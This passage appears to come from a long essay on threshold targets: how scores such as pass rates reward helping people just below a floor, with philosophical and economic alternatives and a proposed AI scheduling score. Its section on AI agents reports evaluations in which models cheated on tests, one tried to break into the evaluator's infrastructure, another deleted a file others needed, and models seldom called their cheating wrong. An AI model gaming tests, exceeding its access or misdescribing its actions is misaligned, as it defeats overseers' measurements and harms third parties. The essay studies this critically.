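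The opinion that matters is that of the people who set the target, because a hospital manager whose bonus depends on a percentage may endorse whatever raises it. NHS England announced its plan for "near miss" breaches in a board report, which makes it hard to call the plan a trick. Ministers, who answer to the public for the target, might have judged it differently if they had seen which patients gained and which did not.

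A designer's endorsement shows only that the system did what the designer wanted. If a council approves of neglecting the worst off, the triage isn't gaming, but the moral objection remains. The test also depends on accurate information. New Zealand's health ministry could have reviewed every recorded stay and approved, because the records showed patients leaving on time.

### How often AI agents exploit a score

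The 2022 paper on reward models set adversarial Goodhart aside because the models it studied were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That is no longer true of leading models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it examined sometimes attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the test. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's infrastructure.

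When the institute asked models about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that training methods matter as well as ability.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on ordinary tasks. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) gives the highest rates as 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8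 percent.

Gray Swan doesn't limit gaming to tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent did free the space, so this is closer to raising a count in a way that harms someone else than to falsifying a record.

Other tests give very different figures. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found cheating rates between 0 and 13.9 percent among 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Making the test environments harder to exploit removed almost 88 percent of the cheating without reducing success on the tasks. But Thaman also found that models with rates near zero on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Rogero cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an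 early version of one coding test.

These figures show that an AI system under pressure to raise a score may interfere with the measurement, and that the risk differs greatly between models. They do not give a general rate of cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling them, because each depends on the tasks, the software around the model, and how much opportunity the model has to inspect the scoring code.

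### Triage by a system that never cheats

An agent could score zero on all of these tests and still practise threshold triage. For example, the system that divides 14 hours of caseworkers' time among six people can keep accurate records, obey every rule and tell the city exactly whom it helped. It really does lift people over the floor, but it still gives nothing to the person at 1.

The AI Security Institute defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the scope of a task or against its rules. Helping the person at 9 is within the task's scope and doesn't break its rules. Someone who reviewed the system's actions one by one would see only useful work, such as securing a disability benefit or preventing a fall in income. They would notice the neglect only by comparing the people who got help with those who did not.

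Research on public services makes a similar distinction. One definition that Tenbensel and colleagues quote restricts gaming to making measured performance "appear better when it is not". Honest triage falls outside this definition because it really does improve measured performance. It belongs to the wider category they call "hitting the target but missing the point", which includes shifting effort towards whatever the target rewards.

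Preventing cheating does not remove the reason for triage either. A system that could falsely record the person at 9 as having reached 10 would not need to spend three hours on them. If the city secures its records, the system can raise the score only by choosing whom to help.

A model that avoids cheating because it tracks what its designer wants might notice that its plan leaves out the person at 1 and ask the city whether it intended this. But a model might also avoid cheating only because it has learned not to break explicit rules, and then it would have no reason to ask.

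An experiment could help distinguish the two. Researchers could give a model the same six people and the same 14 hours in two trials, with records it cannot alter. In one trial they would ask it to maximize the percentage above the floor, and in the other they would add that the city adopted this percentage to reduce severe deprivation. A model that divided the hours identically in both trials would be following the percentage even after learning its purpose.

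## Scores that keep a threshold without abandoning those far below it

A city that doubts an AI system will infer the purpose behind a percentage can give it a different score. The new score should still reflect whether people have enough, since that is why the city set a floor, but it should also give credit for helping someone who will remain below the floor. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such scores, all of which have flaws.

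### Total shortfall, squared shortfall and the lowest level

The smallest change is to add up how far people fall short instead of counting how many do. For the five people at 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9, with a threshold of 10 and a budget of 7, every plan that wastes nothing leaves the same total shortfall. Minimizing total shortfall therefore neither favours nor discourages threshold triage, so small differences in cost could decide who gets the money. If people near the threshold are slightly cheaper to pay because they have bank accounts and fixed addresses, they get all of it.

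Squaring each shortfall breaks the tie in favour of the two poorest, who rise to 5.5 each, but nobody reaches the threshold of 10. Nobody would reach it on any budget below 23 units, because the money goes on bringing the five people level with one another. With 22 units, all five would be at 9.8 and floor compliance would be zero. That result is fine if reaching 10 has no special importance, but a city that set its floor there presumably thought it mattered.

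A third option is maximin, which raises the lowest level as far as possible. When a unit of help does as much for one person as for another, this also produces 5.5, 5.5, 6, 8 and 9. The results differ when the worst-off person is hard to help. Suppose the person at 1 has an illness, and each unit of the budget raises them by only a tenth of a unit. Maximin still gives them all 7 units, and they end up at 1.7. Minimizing squared shortfalls would instead raise the people at 3 and 6 to 8 and leave the person at 1 where they are.

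Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, gives a harsher example. One person is in serious pain, at a welfare level of 8.9, and a thousand others are in almost as much pain, at 9.1. We can either give the first person a chocolate, which raises them to 9, or raise the thousand to 100. Absolute priority for the worst off requires us to give the chocolate.

### Priority that stops at a threshold

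The obvious repair is to give the worse off extra weight without giving them absolute priority, but this still lets small benefits to enough well-off people outweigh large benefits to a few badly off people. Crisp tries a scale on which raising someone from 1 to 2 is worth 100 points, from 2 to 3 is worth 99, and so on down to a single point at the top. Relieving the pain of ten people at 1, which would take each to 51, is worth 37,750 points. Giving an excellent chocolate to 15,000 people at 98, which would take each to 99, is worth 45,000. With enough recipients, the chocolates would score higher on any scale that gives benefits near the top some fixed weight.

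One could give less weight to the number of people who benefit when those people are better off. Crisp replies with a case set in Beverly Hills, where we can give fine wine either to ten people at welfare level 80 or to ten thousand at level 90. If numbers are discounted steeply enough, the ten get the wine, which seems absurd when everyone is doing so well. Crisp concludes that priority for the worse off stops at some level, which he sets at the point where an impartial and compassionate observer would no longer feel compassion.

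Under Crisp's principle, a benefit to people below the threshold matters more the worse off they are, the more of them there are, and the larger the benefit is. Non-trivial benefits to them take absolute priority over any benefit to people above the threshold, among whom nobody has priority. Everyone in the five-person example is below the threshold, so only the weighting matters. If the weights fall steadily as people become better off, the 7 units go to the two poorest, as they do with squared shortfalls. Shields's case is not a problem for Crisp's principle, because it adds nothing for moving someone across the threshold.

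The difficulty now arises for people just above the threshold. If the threshold is 25, Crisp's principle ranks raising one person from 22 to 24 above raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp accepts this because he thinks there is a special reason to help the worst-off person that does not apply to the others. He also considers a contented dog at 3 and a thousand people in considerable pain at 6, with the threshold at 5. The principle seems to require giving the dog better biscuits rather than helping the people, and Crisp says he is prepared to take that view seriously.

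Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, argues that no position for the threshold can satisfy Crisp. It has to be high, or some people above it will still deserve special concern. But the higher it is, the harder it is to believe that a small gain just below it outweighs every gain just above it. Brown (2005), in *Priority or Sufficiency …or Both?*, challenges an earlier step in Crisp's argument. He grants that Crisp's objections defeat the priority views Crisp considers, but proposes another version of prioritarianism meant to avoid them. If such a version works, cases like the chocolates and the wine do not require a threshold.

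### Several thresholds

Benbaji's own solution is to use at least three thresholds and give none of them absolute priority. The lowest separates people who have the mental capacities of a person from those who have lost them. The second separates lives or moments of suffering from those without it. Above the third, small further benefits are luxuries. A benefit matters more if its recipient is below more of these thresholds, and its size matters more than the number of people who share it.

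Suppose a pill could either spare one person a pain, moving them from −1 to 0, or give another person a great pleasure, moving them from 0 to 10. Benbaji would give it to the person in pain, even though the other would gain ten times as much. If the pill would instead move the first person from 0 to 1, they would have no special claim to it. Priority depends on which side of a threshold someone is on, so two people between the same two thresholds have equal claims to an equal benefit, however much their welfare differs.

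This makes the doctrine a poor guide to dividing the 7 units. If 10 is the only nearby threshold, the person at 1 has no stronger claim to a unit than the person at 9. The preference for large benefits over numerous ones suggests giving all 7 units to one person, but it does not settle whether to raise the person at 1 to 8 or the person at 3 to 10. A second threshold at 5 would help, because units given to the two poorest people would count for more until they reached it. But every new threshold needs its own defence, and between thresholds the worse off would still have no stronger claim.

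Robert Huseby also uses more than one threshold. He ties the upper one to contentment and, as Knight reports, gives people below it absolute priority over people above it. Among those below, he gives priority to those furthest from having enough, so he too would spend the 7 units on the two poorest. Knight objects that such priority is excessive in both Huseby's view and Crisp's, partly because it ignores the size of the benefits and the number of people who would receive them.

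These views may be closer to ordinary prioritarianism than they look. Huseby (2017) finds the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's suggestion plausible that prioritarianism amounts to many small shifts in the importance of benefits, while a theory with one threshold has a single shift. Someone who keeps adding thresholds to deal with awkward cases would then end up with a smooth priority view.

### A fixed loss for being below the threshold

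None of the priority rules specifies how much it is worth to get a person over the threshold. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* puts a version of Crisp's view into a formula and shows that giving people below the threshold absolute priority doesn't settle the question. In the formula, people below the threshold count for more the worse off they are, but crossing it may also remove a fixed amount of badness, however close the person already was. If that amount is zero, crossing has no value of its own. As the amount becomes much larger than everything else in the formula, the ranking approaches Frankfurt's count.

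Two economists had already worked out what such a fixed amount does to a budget. Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, distinguish the loss from being poor from the loss from being poorer. The headcount registers only the first, and the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measures with an exponent above zero register only the second. Their new measure adds the two together, as Cato and Chung's formula does. With squared shortfalls, a person at level *y* below a threshold *z* contributes

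*d* + (*z* − *y*)²,

and a person at or above the threshold contributes nothing. (Fields and Bourguignon express shortfalls as fractions of the threshold, which only changes the units.)

Their reason for a fixed loss comes from Adam Smith, who observed that a respectable labourer of his day would have been ashamed to go out without a linen shirt. On their reading, someone a penny short of the price of a shirt suffers all of that shame.

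The best plan for the five people and the budget of 7 depends on the size of *d*. For each number of people who could be lifted to the threshold, the table gives the plan that lifts those who need the least to reach it and spends the rest of the budget on the poorest.

| People lifted | Resulting levels | Sum of squared shortfalls | Fixed losses | Total when *d* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5, 5.5, 6, 8, 9 | 20.25 + 20.25 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 61.5 | 5*d* | 161.5 |
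| 1 | 5, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 25 + 25 + 16 + 4 = 70 | 4*d* | 150 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 6, 10, 10 | 36 + 36 + 16 = 88 | 3*d* | 148 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 10, 10, 10 | 81 + 49 = 130 | 2*d* | 170 |

Lifting the first person over the threshold removes one fixed loss, *d*, but adds 8.5 to the sum of squared shortfalls, so it is worth doing once *d* exceeds 8.5. Lifting the second person adds another 18, and lifting the third another 42. The best plan therefore changes when *d* passes 8.5, 18 and 42, the same points at which it changed for the bonuses in a weighted version of Timmer's view.

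Fields and Bourguignon prove that a mixed plan, which lifts some of the nearest to the threshold and also helps some of the poorest, can be best only if there is a jump at the threshold. This holds for every measure that adds up individual losses and gives a unit more weight the poorer its recipient is. Without a jump, a mixed plan could be improved by taking a cent from someone it lifts exactly to the threshold and giving it to someone it helps but leaves below. The second person is poorer, so they gain more than the first loses. With a jump, taking that cent adds the whole of *d* to the total loss.

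They also show how the mixture changes with the budget. If some people are extremely close to the threshold, the first money always goes to them, because it takes very little money to lift them over it and remove a fixed loss. Beyond a critical budget, some of the money goes to the poorest. Something similar happens in the example with *d* at 20, even though the nearest person is a full unit short. The first unit lifts the person at 9, which reduces the total by 21, compared with 17 if it went to the person at 1. The next two units reduce the total more if they go to the person at 1.

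The attraction of *d* is that it makes explicit how much a crossing is worth. A person 6.5 units short has a squared shortfall of about 42, so officials who set *d* at 42 judge that being even slightly below the threshold is as bad as a 6.5-unit shortfall would be without any fixed loss. They can then debate whether they accept that judgement. A headcount score implies a far more extreme judgement, but officials can use it without ever stating what it implies.

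But *d* needs a justification, and Fields and Bourguignon admit that they found few formal ones in the literature. In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall doubts that there is any if the score measures welfare. Suppose two people would each gain one unit of welfare, but only one of them would cross the threshold. Because the gains are equal, the person who crosses benefits no more than the other. Nor need the crossing be better for third parties or for society's total welfare. Segall concludes that its extra value would have to be impersonal, as the value of equality or desert may be, and he finds no impersonal value that fits.

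The example of the linen shirt does not refute Segall's argument, because the shame of lacking the shirt is itself a loss of welfare. It does justify a jump in a score based on income, if a small rise in income across the threshold brings a large rise in welfare. Segall's argument also concerns only which outcomes are better, not what people are owed. A city that has promised everyone a minimum might set *d* above zero because each person below that minimum can complain of a broken promise. Where neither reason applies, it is hard to see why *d* should be anything but zero.

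### The Sen index and its hidden bonus

Amartya Sen's own replacement for the headcount contains a reward for crossing that is much harder to see. The Sen index is

*S* = *H* × (*I* + (1 − *I*) × *G*),

where *H* is the share of the population below the threshold, *I* is the average shortfall of those people as a fraction of the threshold, and *G* is the Gini coefficient among them, a measure of inequality that is zero when they all have the same income. The index rises if there are more poor people, if they are poorer on average, or if they are more unequal.

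In their 1990 paper, Bourguignon and Fields give an example in which this leads to a mixed plan. In a population of 100, ten people are below a poverty line of $20. One has 10 cents, eight have $10 each, and one has $19.90. The budget is $10.10, exactly enough to lift two people to the line.

| Plan | Incomes of the ten people afterwards | Sen index |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | $0.10, eight at $10, $19.90 | 0.0589 |
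| Poorest first | Nine at about $10.02, $19.90 | 0.0494 |
| Nearest first | $0.10, seven at $10, two at $20 | 0.0493 |
| Mixed | Nine at about $10.01, one at $20 | 0.0450 |

The mixed plan spends 10 cents on the person who is 10 cents short of the threshold and the remaining $10 on the poorest. It seems plainly the best of the three plans. Lifting a second person over the threshold would take all of that $10 and leave somebody with 10 cents.

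The index does not always give such good results. For people at 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9 and a budget of 7, it is 0.396 if nobody is lifted over the threshold, 0.370 if one person is, 0.347 if two are and 0.340 if three are. It is therefore lowest under nearest-first allocation, which a headcount rule also selects. The product of *H* and *I* is 0.32 under all four plans, so the scores differ only because of the inequality term, which covers only people who are still poor. After three people are lifted, this term is small because the two who remain, at 1 and 3, are close together and make up a small share of the population, even though both are very poor.

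Bourguignon and Fields trace the difference between the Sen index and squared shortfalls to Sen's requirement that the index equal *H* times *I* when all the poor have the same income. Because of this requirement, lifting someone over the line from a cent below it lowers the index by a definite amount, which depends on how poor and unequal the other poor people are. With squared shortfalls, the effect of lifting that person shrinks to zero as their starting income approaches the line. The Sen index therefore includes something like *d*, but officials cannot set it and may not know it is there.

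### School scores and a second floor

In *Beyond Proficiency*, Polikoff (2017) wanted American states to stop judging schools by pass rates under the law that replaced No Child Left Behind. He preferred average test scores and recommended, as a second choice, an index with several levels of performance. In his example, a pupil far below the basic standard earns the school no points, and pupils at the next four levels earn it 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1.1 points, with the pass mark at the level worth 1 point.

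On that scale, moving a pupil up from the lowest level earns 0.3 points, as much as moving a pupil from just below the pass mark to the level above it. But a pupil who improves without reaching the next level still earns nothing, so each boundary now works like a small headcount threshold. Suppose the city in the five-person example awarded half a point for reaching 5 and another half for reaching 10. Its 7 units would be enough for at most three crossings. The three that need the fewest units would lift the people at 9 and 8 to 10 and the person at 3 to 5, using 5 units in all. The person at 3, whom a plain headcount rule passes over, would now get help. But the city would lose no points by leaving out the person at 1, and its last 2 units would earn nothing.

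Polikoff therefore wanted as many levels as possible, perhaps a hundred. The federal regulations he was discussing allowed this, as long as extra credit for advanced pupils did not fully make up for pupils below the pass mark. With a hundred equal steps, almost any progress counts, and a given gain is worth about the same wherever it happens. Like total shortfall, the index then fails to give the weakest pupils any preference. To favour them, a state would have to make the lower steps worth more than the upper ones.

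Polikoff also urged states to put as much weight as they could on growth, meaning how much each pupil's score changes from one year to the next. Growth comes closer than a pass rate to measuring what a school has taught, because a pass rate largely reflects which pupils the school enrols. A growth score gives schools a reason to teach a pupil who will fail anyway, but it gives them the same reason to teach one who passed long ago, because growth on its own has no threshold. If an hour of teaching raises strong pupils' scores more than weak pupils', a school scored purely on growth would concentrate on the strong. He argues from the incentives such scores create and cites no results from schools judged by them.

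Another practical method is to report the compliance rate alongside a figure for the worst cases, such as the lowest level anyone is at or the average among the worst tenth. Expected shortfall in finance also averages the worst cases. Publishing both figures makes it harder to present three people at 10 as a success while two others are at 1 and 3, but it leaves open how to weigh one figure against the other.

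A city that wants a rule as well as a report can turn the second figure into a lower floor. For instance, it could tell the system to maximize the number of people at 10 on condition that nobody is left below 5. In the example, bringing the two poorest people to 5 takes 6 units, and the last unit lifts the person at 9. With a lower floor of 4, bringing them up takes 4 units, and the other 3 lift the people at 8 and 9. Fields and Bourguignon's measure selects the first plan when *d* is between 8.5 and 18, and the second when *d* is between 18 and 42. Many officials would probably find it easier to agree on a lower floor than on a value for *d*.

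The lower floor protects people only if it applies to everyone. If the city only told the system to minimize the number of people below 5, a system with 2 units to spend would raise the person at 3 to 5 and leave the person at 1 where they are. The twelve-hour condition on hospital bonuses in England has the same flaw. But a strict condition can be impossible to meet. If the person at 1 gains only a tenth of a unit from each unit spent, no plan with a budget of 7 can bring everyone up to 5, and the city has to decide in advance what the system should do in that case.

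### What the system would have to measure

An AI system will optimize whichever of these scores it is given more thoroughly than an office of caseworkers would, so it matters how the score behaves under heavy optimization and where its data come from. The table shows the plan each rule selects for the 7 units and the records the rule depends on.

| Rule | Resulting levels | What the city must record |
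|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1, 3, 10, 10, 10 | Who is below 10 |
| Total shortfall | Any plan without waste | How far each person is below 10 |
| Squared shortfall | 5.5, 5.5, 6, 8, 9 | The same, with most care at the bottom |
| Raising the lowest level | 5.5, 5.5, 6, 8, 9 | Who is worst off, and how badly |
| Squared shortfall with *d* = 20 | 4, 4, 6, 10, 10 | The same as for squared shortfall |
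| Sen index | 1, 3, 10, 10, 10 | How far each person is below 10 |
| Headcount with nobody below 5 | 5, 5, 6, 8, 10 | Who is below 5 and who is below 10 |
| Growth | Any plan | Each person's level before and after |

Rules with absolute priority are a bad fit for a system that optimizes. A person with ordinary judgement, told to put the worst off first, will stop when further help does them almost no good, but a system that follows the rule literally will keep going because a tiny improvement is nearly always possible. Crisp excludes trivial benefits for this reason, but then somebody has to define "trivial", and the system would have an incentive to look for benefits that only just qualify.

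Squared shortfalls with a moderate *d* work better. They discourage the gamble described earlier, in which a person at 3 can either move to 5 for certain or take a one-in-five chance of reaching 10 and otherwise fall to 0. Moving to 5 leaves a loss of 25 + *d*, and the gamble leaves an expected loss of 80 + 0.8*d*. The gamble is better only if *d* exceeds 275, far above the value at which nearest-first allocation begins in the budget example. The same score also gives the system a reason to keep up the caseworker visits that prevent the person at 1 from falling to 0, because without them that person's squared shortfall would rise from 81 to 100.

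Chatbot schedulers can easily measure severity by recording how late each answer is. An operator could square the delay, or use a penalty that grows with the wait, which engineers have already proposed in place of goodput. A ceiling on the penalty would be sensible, because otherwise one hopelessly late request could hold up all the others.

Grading a chatbot's replies to people in distress is harder, because someone has to decide how much worse one failure is than another. Suppose a developer's 1,000 test replies include 60 that only lack a helpline number and 10 that encourage self-harm, with a missing number counted as 1 point of harm and encouragement as 100. Adding the helpline everywhere then cuts the total from 1,060 to 1,000, a fall of less than 6 percent, while compliance rises from 93 to 99 percent. The weight of 100 is a guess, but so is treating the two failures as equally bad,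 as the compliance rate does. The weighted score does create a new temptation to grade leniently. If the developer's own grading model decides what counts as encouragement, moving a few borderline replies into a milder category would improve the score more than weeks of work on the chatbot.

Welfare is the hardest case, and squared shortfalls also change which welfare records are worth falsifying. Under a headcount, adding a false unit to someone's record improves the score only if it takes them over the line. With squared shortfalls, a false unit for anyone below the line improves the score, and the improvement is largest for the worst off. It is 17 for the person at 1, and 1 plus *d* for the person at 9. The worst off may also be the people whose circumstances are hardest to check, for instance because they have no address. Losing track of them would improve the score even more. If the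 person at 1 disappeared from the records, the sum of squared shortfalls would fall by 81, almost as much as the 89.5 achieved by spending the whole budget of 7 as well as possible.

The city could prevent some of this by fixing the list of people before the system starts work, and counting anyone who goes missing at their last known level or lower. It could also have someone other than the system visit a random sample, with extra visits to people recorded as very badly off or as having improved sharply. The visits would cost money that could have gone on help, and would not be worth it with five people and 7 units. A city with thousands of cases could afford them more easily.

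Squared shortfalls with an openly chosen *d* seem the best of these scores if the city can measure severity independently. Otherwise, a headcount with a second, much lower floor needs less detailed records, because staff only have to establish whether someone is destitute, which is usually easier than placing them on a scale from 0 to 10. The city can also set money aside outside the score for anyone the system cannot bring up to the lower floor.
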